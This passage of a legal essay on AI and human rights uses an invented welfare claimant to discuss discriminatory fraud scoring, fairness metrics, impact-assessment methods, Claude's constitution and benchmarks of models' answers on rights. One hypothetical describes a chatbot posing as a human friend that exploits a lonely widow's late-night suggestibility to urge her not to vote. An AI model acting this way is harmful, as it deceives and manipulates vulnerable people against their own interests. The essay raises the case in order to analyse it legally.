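Two other cases might help Ana. In *Memedova and Others v. North Macedonia* (2023), the Court relied on national and international reports to find that border guards had disproportionately stopped Roma from leaving the country, although the guards' instructions contained no discriminatory wording. An auditor's report on the fraud software could serve the same purpose. In *Basu v. Germany* (2022), the Court required authorities to investigate an arguable claim that police had checked someone's identity because of race. Ana could argue that the office must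 investigate its software too. The government would reply that software has no attitudes, and that the duty in *Basu* was to look for a link between racist attitudes and an official's conduct.

### Proxies and intersecting grounds

Postcodes can act as proxies for ethnic origin, and the table shows how they alone could produce the difference in Ana's city.

| Where claimants live | Flagged, foreign parents | Flagged, other claimants |
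|---|---|---|
| Six postcodes with extra points | 182 of 1,400 (13%) | 104 of 800 (13%) |
| Elsewhere | 18 of 600 (3%) | 216 of 7,200 (3%) |
| Whole city | 200 of 2,000 (10%) | 320 of 8,000 (4%) |

Within each area, the software flags both groups at the same rate. The citywide rates differ because 70% of claimants with foreign parents live in the six postcodes, compared with 10% of other claimants. The office could truthfully say that it ignores ethnicity and treats neighbours alike. That would be a good answer to a claim of direct discrimination, unless officials had chosen the postcodes because of who lived there. It would not answer a claim of indirect discrimination, which is about the effect on the whole group.

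Deleting the postcode might not solve the problem, because the software could find a similar pattern in spending habits, and that pattern would be harder to detect if ethnicity were also deleted from the records.

Discrimination can also affect people who share two characteristics, such as sex and ethnic origin. Suppose each group in Ana's city is half women, and another version of the software produces the same totals. Among claimants with foreign parents, it flags 16% of women and 4% of men. Among the other claimants, it flags 2.5% of women and 5.5% of men. An auditor who compared all women with all men would find the same rate for both, 5.2% (260 of 5,000). An auditor who compared only by parentage would find the difference between 10% and 4%, but would miss that it disadvantages only women, because the software flags men with foreign parents less often than other men.

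Article 14's open list of grounds does not prevent a claim based on several grounds together, but the Court has sometimes avoided the issue. In *V.C. v. Slovakia* (2011) and *I.G. and Others v. Slovakia* (2012), about Roma women sterilised without their consent, it found violations of Articles 3 and 8 and saw no need to examine Article 14 separately. These cases therefore give little guidance on how to prove such discrimination.

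### When fairness measures conflict

So far, the figures show only whom the software flagged, not who committed fraud. Suppose the office investigates everyone and finds 200 fraudulent claimants in each group, which is 10% of claimants with foreign parents and 2.5% of the others.

| Result | Foreign parents | Other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claimants flagged | 164 of 200 (82%) | 164 of 200 (82%) |
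| Honest claimants flagged | 36 of 1,800 (2%) | 156 of 7,800 (2%) |
| Total flagged | 200 | 320 |
| Flags that are correct | 82% | 51% |

The software has equal error rates in both groups, missing 18% of fraudulent claimants and wrongly flagging 2% of honest ones. But its predictive value, the share of flags that are correct, is about four in five for people with foreign parents and only about half for everyone else.

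Suppose the office replaces this software with a version that wrongly flags only 36 claimants without foreign parents and otherwise gives the same results. Flags are now correct 82% of the time in both groups. But the software wrongly flags 2% of honest claimants with foreign parents and fewer than 0.5% of those without. An honest claimant with foreign parents is now more than four times as likely to lose her payments by mistake as an honest claimant without them.

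Better programming cannot generally remove this conflict. Let *p* be the share of a group that commits fraud, *t* the share of fraudulent claimants whom the software flags, and *f* the share of honest claimants whom it flags. The predictive value is *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*). If *t* and *f* are the same for both groups but *p* differs, the predictive values must differ, unless the software catches no fraud or never flags an honest person.

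Article 14 requires courts to compare people in relevantly similar situations, so which measure should be equal depends on whom the court compares. Comparing all claimants, the approach taken in *D.H.*, shows a difference in how often the software flags each group. Comparing honest claimants points towards equal error rates, while comparing flagged claimants points towards equal predictive value. Ana, if she is honest, would naturally choose the honest claimants. The office might prefer the flagged ones, because it wants its inspectors to find fraud equally often in both groups.

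Both sides would also need reliable data on fraud. If the office inspects only the people it flags, it cannot know how many fraudulent claimants it misses. If it sets a different score threshold for each ethnic group to equalise the results, it treats people differently because of their origin and must justify that as well. A court can require the office to explain its choice and can reject a disproportionate one, but it would have to develop its own preference for a particular measure. Article 26 of the Covenant and Protocol 12 to the European Convention apply to more situations than the Convention's Article 14, but they do not specify a measure either.

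## Using the articles to assess systems and to train and test language models

Judges usually examine a system only after it has affected someone. A human rights impact assessment is meant to find harm earlier. A team works out which rights a planned system could affect and how badly, and the developer changes the design. Companies commissioned such assessments for mines and other large projects before anyone adapted them to AI. Developers and researchers also use the articles to train and test language models.

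### Choosing and scoring the rights at risk

A traditional human rights impact assessment takes eight to twelve months, which is too long for most software. Mantelero and Esposito (2021), in *An evidence-based methodology for human rights impact assessment (HRIA)*, designed a version small enough for a single product. To decide which rights it should cover, they read more than 700 decisions and documents by data protection authorities in six European countries and found many rights at stake besides non-discrimination. An Italian decision, for example, concerned the collection of identification data at a trade union rally, which could discourage people from attending.

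The list is a better basis than imagining what might go wrong, because it reflects problems regulators have dealt with. But these regulators deal with personal data, so their files would seldom include harm from a system that uses none.

The assessment then works like this:

1. The team describes the product, its users, the data it collects and the countries where it will be on sale. It also identifies the relevant laws and courts, and the people it should consult.
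2. For each right at risk, the team estimates likelihood from two scores between 1 and 4. Probability is the chance that the harm occurs, and exposure is the share of the identified rights-holders whom it could affect.
3. The team estimates severity from two more scores, for the gravity of the harm and the effort needed to overcome it. An annoyance that costs someone a little time scores 1 for effort, an economic loss scores 3, and death scores 4.
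4. A table combines likelihood and severity into an overall impact, which is low, medium, high or very high.
5. The developer changes the product, starting with the worst impact, and the team scores it again. The team can also discount a risk for legal reasons, for instance if the law requires the feature that causes it.

Experts assign every score based on their knowledge of case law and the literature, so the scores can be used to rank concerns but not to measure them. Mantelero and Esposito also advise against relying on an average across rights, because an average treats all rights as equally important.

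They tried the method on Hello Barbie, a talking doll that Mattel no longer sells. A child held down a button on the doll's belt and spoke, and software in the cloud chose a reply from more than 8,000 scripted lines. The company stored the recordings, and parents could listen to them. The table gives the scores for the basic design.

| Right | Probability | Exposure | Likelihood | Gravity | Effort | Severity | Overall impact |
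|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy and data protection | High | Very high | Very high | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Freedom of thought | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| Psychological and physical safety | Medium | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |

Freedom of thought is on the list because some of the doll's lines conveyed values, such as "It's so cool that you want to be a mom someday". No parent would read all 8,000 lines in advance, so the doll could interfere with parents' freedom to guide their children's moral and religious education. Mantelero and Esposito relied here on the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, but Article 18 of the ICCPR and Article 2 of Protocol 1 to the European Convention protect the same freedom against the state.

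Mantelero and Esposito thought the doll's history confirmed their scores, since parents had worried most about personal data and hacking. This is weak confirmation, because the two researchers knew that history when they chose the scores. They also had no parents or regulators to consult, so they had to assume what those groups would have said.

The second round of scoring is less convincing than the first. Mantelero and Esposito assumed several improvements, such as switching off the AI functions by default and not using children's conversations for marketing. They then lowered exposure from very high to low, reasoning that only special circumstances, mainly a malicious attack, could now harm a child. But exposure is meant to be the share of people at risk, and an attacker could still target any child who owned the doll. Mantelero and Esposito also described the new likelihood as low and,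 a few lines later, as medium. The overall impact is medium with either likelihood, which shows how coarse the scale is.

Ana's welfare office would face the same ambiguity. Its fraud software scores all 10,000 claimants in the city and stops payments to 520 of them. One official could enter 4 for exposure because the software processes every claimant's data, while another could enter 1 because only about one claimant in twenty loses money.

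A "medium" impact also has no equivalent in the case law. A court would ask whether the interference with Ana's rights was lawful and necessary, and it would not dismiss her claim because few others had suffered. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024) discusses a similar assessment under EU law. It argues that a high risk to fundamental rights is unacceptable unless the Act itself makes an exception, which is a stricter standard than ordinary risk management applies.

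Mantelero and Esposito did not score their other case, a smart-city plan in Canada, in the same way. A full assessment would have needed extensive fieldwork, and they wanted to argue instead that assessing each system in a city separately can miss their combined effect. For instance, parking sensors and smart electricity meters might each reveal little about a resident, but together they could show when she leaves home and returns.

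### HUDERIA

HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's own method for assessing risks to and impacts on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, leaves far more to the team. The Alan Turing Institute in London prepared the original proposal, and the Council's Committee on Artificial Intelligence adopted the methodology on 28 November 2024. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) combines the methodology with supporting material that the Committee of Ministers approved in February 2026. The method has four elements.

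1. **Context-based risk analysis.** The team describes the system, looks for risk factors in its purpose, design and deployment, and lists the rights it could affect. It can stop here if the risks are insignificant, or drop the system if it is incompatible with human rights.
2. **Stakeholder engagement.** The team consults people whom the system may affect, after considering what its own members' backgrounds might lead them to overlook.
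3. **Risk and impact assessment.** For each harm, the team estimates scale (how serious it is), scope (how many people it affects and for how long), reversibility and probability.
4. **Mitigation plan.** The team decides how to prevent or reduce each harm, considers how victims can obtain a remedy, and plans regular reviews.

Users may change the order, leave parts out, and express the results in numbers or words. The method suggests that teams give weight to grave harms that affect few people, which reduces the problem with exposure in the 2021 method.

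The Council of Europe's *Methodology for the Risk and Impact Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), the text that the committee adopted, states that HUDERIA is not mandatory, has no legal effect and is not an aid to interpreting the Framework Convention. The Council of Europe's announcement, *HUDERIA* (2024), says the methodology "requires regular reassessments", but this is not a legal requirement. A state that joins the treaty can use a different method if it meets the treaty's own rules on managing risk. An assessment matters more in court when legislation requires one, as it did in *Bridges*, the case against South Wales Police.

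The supporting material includes 17 areas of concern, each with a list of relevant treaty provisions. Thirteen of the lists cite the European Convention, 11 cite the ICCPR and none cites the Universal Declaration. The lists for employment, children, and health and social security cite none of the three instruments. Some gaps are hard to explain. For example, the list for assembly and association cites Article 21 of the ICCPR, on assembly, but not Article 22, on association. The Council of Europe describes the lists as illustrative, so an article's absence from a list is poor evidence that it does not apply.

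Transparency and human oversight appear mainly as conditions whose absence makes harm more likely, not as areas of their own. For instance, one risk factor is an "illusory" sense of oversight, in which a person nominally supervises a system but in practice relies on its output. This fits the treaties well, since they contain no general rule requiring transparency or human oversight.

HUDERIA would work fairly well for Ana's case. Its list for family life and social care, which covers public benefits, includes privacy, equality, property and social security. Her lawyer would plead the first three in Strasbourg.

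Whether the method improves real systems is unknown. The Council launched a HUDERIA Academy and a platform on 16 June 2025 to put the method into practice, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of Europe launched HUDERIA methodology for risk and impact assessment*. No pilot results seem to have appeared since. The April 2026 edition still listed the detailed guidance on consulting stakeholders as due to be developed later that year.

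### Whether assessors choose the same rights

There also seems to be no published test in which two teams independently assessed the same AI system. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* recommends that assessors report how far their experts agreed, which would at least produce some data.

The Council of Europe's handbook for officials, dated January 2026, and the HUDERIA material approved a month later both list rights by sector, which unintentionally provides a rough comparison.

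| Sector | Handbook | HUDERIA |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | Private life, life, ban on inhuman treatment, non-discrimination | Integrity and dignity, liberty, privacy, equality, thought and religion, health, children, environment |
| Education | Education, privacy, non-discrimination | Education, equality, thought and religion, children, culture |
| Employment | Privacy, non-discrimination, expression, assembly and association | Integrity and dignity, privacy, equality, assembly and association, labour rights, health and social security |

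Equality appears in every cell, but the lists differ on much else. HUDERIA omits privacy for schools, even though the French ruling on facial recognition in high schools and the Dutch ruling on webcams in exams were both about private life. It also omits expression at work. HUDERIA covers many more treaties than the handbook, which is mainly a guide to the European Convention. That explains some of the extra entries but not these omissions. A team that worked only through the sector list might miss the privacy problem in a school, although a careful team would probably notice it because HUDERIA's risk factors include a question about personal data.

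For *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025), a study of cultural bias in language models, two of the researchers judged whether each of 150 answers violated any of the Universal Declaration's 30 articles, then used their judgments to check an automated assessor. The assessor made mistakes mainly on complex questions that depended on context, where the two researchers had also interpreted the rights differently.

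### The Universal Declaration as a source of values for AI

Anyone who trains a language model has to decide which values it should follow. In *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI*, Prabhakaran, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) objected that machine-learning researchers, most of them in Western institutions, were building their own values into products for the whole world without saying so. They proposed human rights as an alternative with wider support, and illustrated the approach with three rights. They treated rights partly as moral claims, so their argument does not depend on whether the Universal Declaration binds companies.

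- **Freedom from discrimination.** Article 2 of the Declaration lists language and religion alongside race and sex, but fairness research had mostly followed American law and neglected the first two. If a moderation system removes more posts in one dialect than in others, it affects both free expression and equality in exercising it.
- **Health.** The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights refers to the "highest attainable standard" of health. If AI makes diagnosis cheaper, a poor country can attain more, so the right might eventually include access to AI services. Clinics in India already used machine learning to screen for an eye disease caused by diabetes.
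- **A share in science.** Article 27 of the Declaration supports spreading the benefits of AI widely and including neglected groups in research.

Prabhakaran and colleagues answered four objections. Critics such as the historian Samuel Moyn argue that rights do not adequately cover collective goods or the distribution of wealth. Prabhakaran and colleagues accepted this, and replied that respect for rights is necessary for ethical AI but not sufficient. They gave much the same answer to the complaint that rights ignore animals and other non-human life. To the objection that moral norms vary between cultures, they replied that the Declaration is a minimal response to threats that people face everywhere. They conceded that Western governments have used human rights for political ends, but pointed out that anti-colonial movements relied on them too.

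These answers are reasonable for someone choosing values, but less useful to someone looking for a legal duty under the ICCPR or the European Convention, which leave out two of the three rights. Prabhakaran and colleagues also wrote that a system which treats people differently by race or gender, with negative consequences and without due cause, in itself violates the right to be free from discrimination. That may be true of the moral right, but a violation of the treaties also requires a state to be responsible.

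### The Declaration in Claude's constitution

In May 2023, the AI company Anthropic published a constitution for its language model Claude, a list of principles that it used in training. In one stage of training, a model compared two answers to the same question and chose the one that better fitted one of the principles. Anthropic then used large numbers of these choices to reward Claude for giving answers like the ones chosen. Anthropic took several of the principles from the Universal Declaration and listed the article numbers beside them. The others came from sources such as Apple's terms of service, which Anthropic included because the Declaration, written in 1948, did not deal with problems like online impersonation.

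Articles 2 and 3 became instructions close to their original wording. The table shows what happened to most of the rest.

| Articles | The model should prefer the answer that | Missing from the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Most supports freedom, equality and "a sense of brotherhood" | Dignity |
| 4 and 5 | Most opposes slavery, torture, cruelty and degrading treatment | The absolute nature of the bans |
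| 6 to 10 | More clearly recognises equality, recognition, fair treatment and protection against discrimination | Remedies, arbitrary arrest, independent tribunals |
| 11 to 17 | Most respects privacy, independence, reputation, family, property and association | Presumption of innocence, free movement, asylum, nationality |
| 18 to 20 | Most respects thought, conscience, opinion, expression, assembly and religion | The freedom to seek information |
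| 21 to 27 | Most respects rights to work, take part in government, rest, living standards, education, healthcare, culture and equal treatment | Social security, trade unions, a share in science |

The rewording removed most of the procedural rights, including those that best support accountability and the chance to contest decisions. It also omitted Article 29, which explains when a state may limit a right. The model only had to choose which of two answers showed more respect for the right, whereas a court asks whether an interference is justified. If both answers were bad, the better one would still be chosen. An answer that respected privacy too much, for instance by refusing to help a journalist investigate a minister, could also be chosen.

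These losses were probably unavoidable in a list of one-sentence instructions. A chatbot cannot hold a trial or grant asylum, so Anthropic had to rewrite the articles as instructions it could follow. The constitution is evidence that engineers can turn articles into training material, but not that the resulting model complies with them. Anthropic does not appear to have published a test that isolates the effect of the principles taken from the Declaration.

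In January 2026, Anthropic replaced the list with a much longer document that explains why it wants Claude to hold certain values. The company expected explanations to help the model more than separate rules would in unfamiliar situations. Under the new constitution, Claude is meant to weigh considerations such as privacy, equal treatment, access to information, and political and religious freedom against one another and against possible harm. A few absolute prohibitions remain, including one on helping to create biological weapons. This weighing is closer to how courts treat qualified rights than choosing the better of two answers was. But the new document does not link its instructions to numbered articles, so readers can no longer trace an instruction to the Declaration.

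### Testing models against the Declaration

Two studies from 2026 tested finished models by asking them about rights. For *UDHRBench*, Raad, Morssy and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,124 questions covering all 30 articles of the Universal Declaration and put them to four chatbots between November 2025 and February 2026. Half asked for a yes or no with a short justification. The others used scenarios, dilemmas or loaded assumptions to draw out the model's reasoning. Two of the researchers then judged whether each answer upheld the Declaration.

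| Judgment | ChatGPT 5.1 | Grok 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Fanar 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 73.1% | 45.4% | 48.8% | 50.3% |
| Partially aligned | 15.5% | 12.5% | 15.5% | 27.0% |
| Misaligned | 11.2% | 42.1% | 35.8% | 10.2% |
| No usable answer | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 12.5% |

Fanar, a Qatari model, had a low misalignment rate partly because a filter blocked many of its answers. The models rarely rejected a right openly. More often, they used arguments about efficiency, science or risk to reach a conclusion that conflicted with one. When asked whether a state should accept a death-row prisoner's offer to take part in medical experiments, ChatGPT said yes, because the prisoner had consented.

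The figures look alarming partly because the questions were deliberately harder than ordinary conversation, and Raad and colleagues describe the result as a stress test. A bigger problem is that they counted an answer as misaligned if it justified violating a right for the sake of security, efficiency or social order. This legal standard took in answers that a human-rights court might well accept, since most rights are qualified.

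One question was about detaining a man who had made credible public death threats but had not used violence. Grok and Gemini supported detention with judicial oversight. The researchers marked both as misaligned because they read Article 9 as explicitly prohibiting detention for anticipated conduct. Article 9 prohibits "arbitrary" detention and does not mention anticipated conduct. Article 5 of the European Convention expressly allows arrest when reasonably necessary to prevent an offence, and a death threat is often already an offence.

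The right to property had the highest misalignment rate. Article 17 of the Universal Declaration protects only against "arbitrary" deprivation of property, and Protocol 1 to the European Convention lets states override the right in the public interest. When Grok favoured taking an indigenous burial ground for a hospital serving 50,000 people, it may have given too little weight to the community's culture and religion, but judges could disagree about whether the taking was proportionate.

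The two researchers, who had also written the questions, checked each other's judgments on 270 answers and agreed on 82%. This is good agreement for such difficult material, but it shows only that two colleagues shared a standard, which may not have been legally correct. It also provides little evidence about whether assessors choose the same rights, because every question already had an article attached.

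Raad and colleagues then tried to automate the marking. The best automated judge came close to the human labels on clear cases, scoring 89.8% on a measure that combines missed violations with false alarms. The judges disagreed widely on answers the researchers had labelled partially aligned. Under the same instructions, one OpenAI model classified 62% of these answers as misaligned, while Fanar classified 91% as aligned.

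In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) tested how strongly eleven models endorse government restrictions on rights. They used GPT-4.1 to write 144 scenarios in which a government restricts a right under Articles 4 to 27, either mildly or severely, in normal times, during civil unrest or after a natural disaster. They then translated the scenarios from English into seven other languages, for a total of 1,152 versions. Scores ran from 1, for strongly rejecting the restriction, to 5, for strongly endorsing it.

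The models accepted limits on economic, social and cultural rights more readily than limits on civil and political ones. They also accepted restrictions more readily in an emergency, especially a natural disaster. This is not necessarily an error, since Article 4 of the Covenant and Article 15 of the European Convention let states suspend some rights in a public emergency. Neither article lets states suspend freedom from torture, which was among the rights the models supported most strongly.

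The effect of language is harder to defend, because the law does not change with the language of the question. Most models endorsed restrictions more often in Chinese and Hindi than in English, and the average for GPT-3.5 was 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi. Machine translation may explain some of the difference, although the researchers translated the scenarios back into English and found the meaning mostly intact.

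Samway and colleagues repeated part of the test with scenarios based on the European Convention. The pattern was similar, with a correlation of 0.66, so the results do not depend entirely on the Declaration's wording. GPT-4.1 also did the scoring. When two people scored 100 of the same answers, they agreed exactly only 56% of the time but were within one point of each other 95% of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

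The scores also depended heavily on instructions. Samway and colleagues told each model to act as a staunch defender either of individual rights or of government authority. In English, switching between the two moved the average score by 3.1 points out of a possible 4. Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, had one of the lowest scores without instructions, at 2.27, but came close to 5 as a defender of government authority. Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at 2.4 in that role. Its constitution may have helped, but the study can't show this because it did not vary how the models were trained.

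Both studies recorded what models write when asked about rights. If Ana's welfare office used a language model to assess claims, such a test could show whether the model's answers support privacy in a hypothetical case. A court would want to know what data the office had given the model, which law allowed this, whether claimants with foreign parents lost their payments more often, and whether anyone could correct a mistake. The office could fail on all four points even if the model had answered every test question perfectly.

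## Explanation, human decision, dignity and company duties: where no article clearly applies

Ana, the invented claimant who lost eight weeks of benefit over a fraud score of 78, has two complaints that no article of the three instruments clearly covers. The welfare office won't tell her how it reached the score, and no official looked at her file before the payments stopped. Some lawyers want new rights to fill such gaps, while others expect courts to find enough protection in the existing ones.

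### Shany's seven proposed rights

*The Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill of Human Rights* (Shany, 2025) makes a detailed case for new rights. Yuval Shany, a law professor who once chaired the UN Human Rights Committee, discussed the idea with experts at four meetings organised with research centres at Oxford, Geneva, Harvard and Pretoria. Most of the experts thought human-rights standards written for AI would be useful, but they disagreed about whether a new bill of rights was necessary.

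Shany argues that existing AI texts don't work like human rights. A human right belongs to everyone, nobody can take it away, it ranks above ordinary law, and it mainly binds states. Its wording is fairly specific without being technical. In his view, the GDPR's rule against fully automated decisions falls short partly because people can consent to such decisions, and online consent is often a formality. He finds the Framework Convention too general. According to people involved in the negotiations, its drafters considered a detailed list of rights but dropped the idea as politically unrealistic.

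| Proposed right | Existing rights that partly cover it | What it would add |
|---|---|---|
| Access to AI systems | Health, education, work, a share in the benefits of science | A claim to safe and affordable systems, as resources allow |
| Privacy protection from harmful AI | Privacy | Detailed rules on training data, inferences and consent |
| Freedom from algorithmic bias and unfairness | Non-discrimination | Testing for disparities, and cover for groups that discrimination law does not usually protect |
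| Transparency and explainability | Bans on arbitrary action, fair trial, information, remedy | Notice and explanations, including from companies |
| Freedom from algorithmic manipulation | Thought, opinion, privacy, elections | Protection from influence that falls short of control |
| Human decision and human contact | Fair trial and the ban on degrading treatment, in a few situations | A general right to opt out of automated decisions or have a person review them |
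| Accountability for harm | Remedy | Rules for dividing responsibility among everyone who builds and uses a system |

All seven rights would have limits, and the document would at first be non-binding. The experts considered a worldwide treaty unlikely because of international tensions and the US government's hostility to AI regulation. Shany hopes the document will develop like the Universal Declaration, which had no legal force in 1948 but became the basis for two treaties in 1966.

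### A right to an explanation

Shany accepts that existing rights contain parts of a duty to explain. A state may not detain someone or intrude on her privacy arbitrarily, and it is hard to show that a decision was not arbitrary without giving reasons. Courts must also give reasons for their judgments. But each of these duties applies only in its own field. Elsewhere, lawyers have traditionally regarded giving reasons as good government rather than a human right, and they have seldom applied the idea to private companies.

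Lawyers who think existing rights are sufficient can argue that Ana does not need a separate right to an explanation. Her score interferes with her private life, so the government has to justify it under Article 8 of the European Convention. It can hardly do that if it won't tell the judges what the score measures, which is largely why the Dutch government lost the SyRI case. Ana also has a right to a remedy, which is of little use if she doesn't know what to contest.

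Courts have extended old articles in this way before. *The Emergence of (New) Digital Human Rights*, a book chapter on such proposals, gives the example of the protection of letters, which now covers internet communication. The chapter expects this kind of interpretation to suffice in most cases. In *Biancardi v. Italy* (2021), the Strasbourg Court in effect upheld a "right to be forgotten" without using that name. It accepted a ruling against a journalist who had been slow to remove an article about criminal proceedings from search results. In 2023, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights recognised a right to control information about oneself under a 1969 treaty.

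This answer is fairly convincing for decisions by public authorities, although Ana would have to sue first, and the explanation would go mainly to the judge. It is much weaker for decisions by private companies. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a woman a contract because an automated credit check had rated her as unlikely to pay. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that the GDPR entitled her to learn the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Without the GDPR, she would have had to argue that her government had failed to protect her from the credit agency, and no international court has yet accepted that argument for an unexplained credit score.

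The new right would not guarantee an explanation either. Shany wants explanations to be both intelligible to a layperson and "authentic", meaning true to how the system produced its result. Ana's score is easy to explain in this way. Her postcode added 15 points, and without them she would have scored 63 and kept her payments. Shany concedes that meeting both conditions may be impossible for a large neural network. He says authorities would then have to weigh the system's usefulness against its harm and decide whether to give it up or use it unexplained. He would also allow exceptions for trade secrets, for cost, and for cases in which people could use the explanation to cheat the system. Ana's office would certainly claim the last exception. But it would have to justify not giving her an explanation, and none of the three instruments clearly requires that justification now.

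### A right to a human decision

Others proposed a right to a human decision well before Shany did. In 2016, a group of mainly German experts drafted a charter of digital rights for the EU that included human review of automated decisions. In 2021, the lawyer and novelist Ferdinand von Schirach proposed a rule that "major decisions must be taken by a human being", and more than 270,000 people supported his list of new rights. According to *The Emergence of (New) Digital Human Rights*, EU institutions did not respond directly to either proposal.

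Shany gives two reasons for the right. Automated decisions may be wrong, biased or impossible to explain, and they may offend people's dignity even when they are right. Software has no empathy and treats a person as a set of data, and being subject to its authority can be humiliating. The dignity reason does not depend on how accurate the software is, while the first reason weakens as systems improve. Shany himself proposes a right of access to AI, partly because it may do some jobs better than people.

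His right would cover decisions with serious consequences, such as those on immigration, welfare, jobs, credit and medical treatment. It would also cover recommendations that officials routinely follow. It would not cover social media feeds, and a government could automate parking fines if people had an effective way to appeal. Consent would not be enough for a fully automated decision in a criminal case or a medical decision about life and death. He would add a right to human contact in sensitive relationships, such as those between teacher and student or doctor and patient.

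Those who rely on existing rights can point out that the articles already give a judge, tribunal or other authority a role at important stages, and that the drafters presumably expected these to be human. Shany's proposal is also closer to this position than it first appears, because he would accept either effective human oversight or an effective appeal to a person. When a public decision affects someone's rights, such an appeal is close to the remedy that Article 13 of the European Convention already requires.

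That compromise fits his first reason better than his second. A later appeal does not remove the indignity if it lies in being subject to a machine's authority. If an appeal does solve the problem, then the problem was mainly uncorrected mistakes, which a good remedy can deal with. Ana's case falls between the two. An inspector does review her file, but the software's decision stands for eight weeks, and during that time she has no income from the office. She could argue under Article 13 that such a slow review is not effective, but only if she has an arguable complaint under another article. The right Shany proposes would let her make the same argument without that other complaint.

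The new right would therefore add most in decisions by private employers and lenders and in human contact, which has almost no basis in the existing articles. Courts have not interpreted the ban on inhuman treatment as a ban on treatment by something that isn't human, and they are unlikely to do so for the first time in a case about a school chatbot.

### Dignity as a reason and as a right

Dignity could support several of these claims if an applicant could rely on it directly, but the Strasbourg Court uses it to decide what other articles cover. In *Bouyid v. Belgium* (2015), police officers had slapped two brothers once each at a police station. A smaller panel of the Court had found the slaps too minor to breach Article 3. The Grand Chamber disagreed by 14 votes to 3. It reasoned that an unnecessary blow to the face of someone under police control diminishes their dignity enough to make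 the treatment degrading.

The Court treats personal autonomy similarly. In *Pretty v. the United Kingdom* (2002), a paralysed and dying woman wanted an assurance that the authorities would not prosecute her husband if he helped her to die. The judges described autonomy as an important principle behind Article 8, and therefore accepted that the law might interfere with her private life. She lost because they considered the ban on assisted suicide justified.

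In both cases the applicant relied on a numbered article, and dignity or autonomy helped determine its scope. Neither could have replaced the article, because the Court can hear complaints only about rights in the Convention and its protocols. Some national courts have more freedom. Germany's constitution protects dignity in its first article, and in 1983 the German Constitutional Court relied on that article, together with the right to develop one's personality, to recognise a right to control one's personal data.

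The best argument for using dignity more broadly is that the Court has called respect for it part of the Convention's very essence, so judges should not leave people unprotected merely because the drafters had never seen a scoring system. *Bouyid* also shows that dignity can reverse the result of a case. A lawyer could rely on dignity to defend a prisoner whom guards strip-searched every day because software had rated him dangerous. Ana's score falls far short of degrading treatment under Article 3, so dignity would mostly strengthen an Article 8 claim that she could make anyway.

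Dignity is also vague enough to support opposite conclusions. One patient may find it degrading to describe her symptoms to a machine, while another may prefer a machine because she is embarrassed to tell a doctor. Shany would respect either choice where there are suitable safeguards. That seems sensible, but it relies more on autonomy than on dignity.

The Framework Convention may eventually make the idea more precise. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a legal paper on the treaty, argues that the treaty's principles, including dignity and autonomy, can guide how human-rights standards develop. A judge could then cite Article 7 of the treaty when deciding whether an AI system degrades people.

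### Persuasion by AI and freedom of thought

Freedom of thought is absolute, so no government could justify AI persuasion that violated it by arguing that the persuasion was useful or proportionate. The disagreement is therefore about what counts as a violation.

The narrow view is that only coercion, or something close to it, violates freedom of thought. Article 18 of the Covenant mentions coercion but not persuasion. Shany takes roughly this view of the existing law. He thinks it already absolutely prohibits controlling people's thoughts, but that most manipulation by AI is a weaker influence that steers people without controlling them.

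Several international officials took a broader view in a joint declaration in October 2025, which does not bind any court. They were the experts on free expression at the UN, the Organization of American States and the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, and the media freedom representative of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. In a passage that Shany quotes, they described an absolute right to form opinions free from "non-consensual interference and manipulation", and said that AI intrudes on this right when it undermines human autonomy.

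Two Greek cases on religious conversion give this view some support. In *Kokkinakis v. Greece* (1993), the Strasbourg Court distinguished ordinary religious persuasion from "improper proselytism", which can include pressure on people in distress. In *Larissis and Others v. Greece* (1998), it allowed Greece to punish air force officers for trying to convert airmen under their command, who could not easily walk away. It did not allow Greece to punish them for approaching civilians. Pressure can thus be improper without force or threats. But the applicants in both cases were the persuaders, so the rulings show that a state may restrict some persuasion to protect other people. They don't establish that the people being persuaded could have demanded that protection.

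Two invented election campaigns show how hard it is to define manipulation. In one, a party uses AI to write fifty versions of a leaflet and sends each voter the one most likely to interest her. In the other, a chatbot poses as a human friend to a lonely widow, learns that she is most suggestible late at night, and urges her not to vote. Neither involves coercion. A ban on all non-consensual manipulation would cover the chatbot, and might cover the leaflets too, since nobody agreed to receive a personalised one. If the right that the ban protects is absolute, a court could not consider that the leaflets are political expression or that they probably changed few votes.

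Judges faced with that choice would probably define manipulation very narrowly, so the broader view would achieve little. Shany proposes a separate right with limits, under which courts would consider both the method and the harm. He would allow campaigns that nudge people to stop smoking, and would let people enjoy treating an AI companion as if it were real. The EU's AI Act similarly bans subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques only if they materially distort someone's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

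The existing articles could plausibly protect the widow against the chatbot's deception, especially if her lawyer adds the rights to privacy and free elections, but they do not plausibly cover the leaflets. A general principle against manipulation by AI is linked to freedom of thought only by inference, and the link is weaker the less coercive the technique is.

### Harm to groups

International complaints depend on identifiable victims. Under the European Convention, a group can apply together, but its members must claim to be victims themselves. Campaigners generally cannot sue on behalf of the public. Complaints to the UN Committee must come from individuals, though several can file one together. Shany considers this kind of enforcement largely ineffective against AI because the harm is often spread across many people who can't see where it came from.

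In Ana's city, the fraud software mistakenly stops the payments of 36 of the 1,800 honest claimants with foreign parents. Suppose the city carelessly makes a faulty update that adds 18 people to those 36. The office has deleted the old version, so nobody can find out who the 18 are. Each of the 54 can complain about her own lost payments, but none can show that the update caused the loss, because the chance that it did is only one in three.

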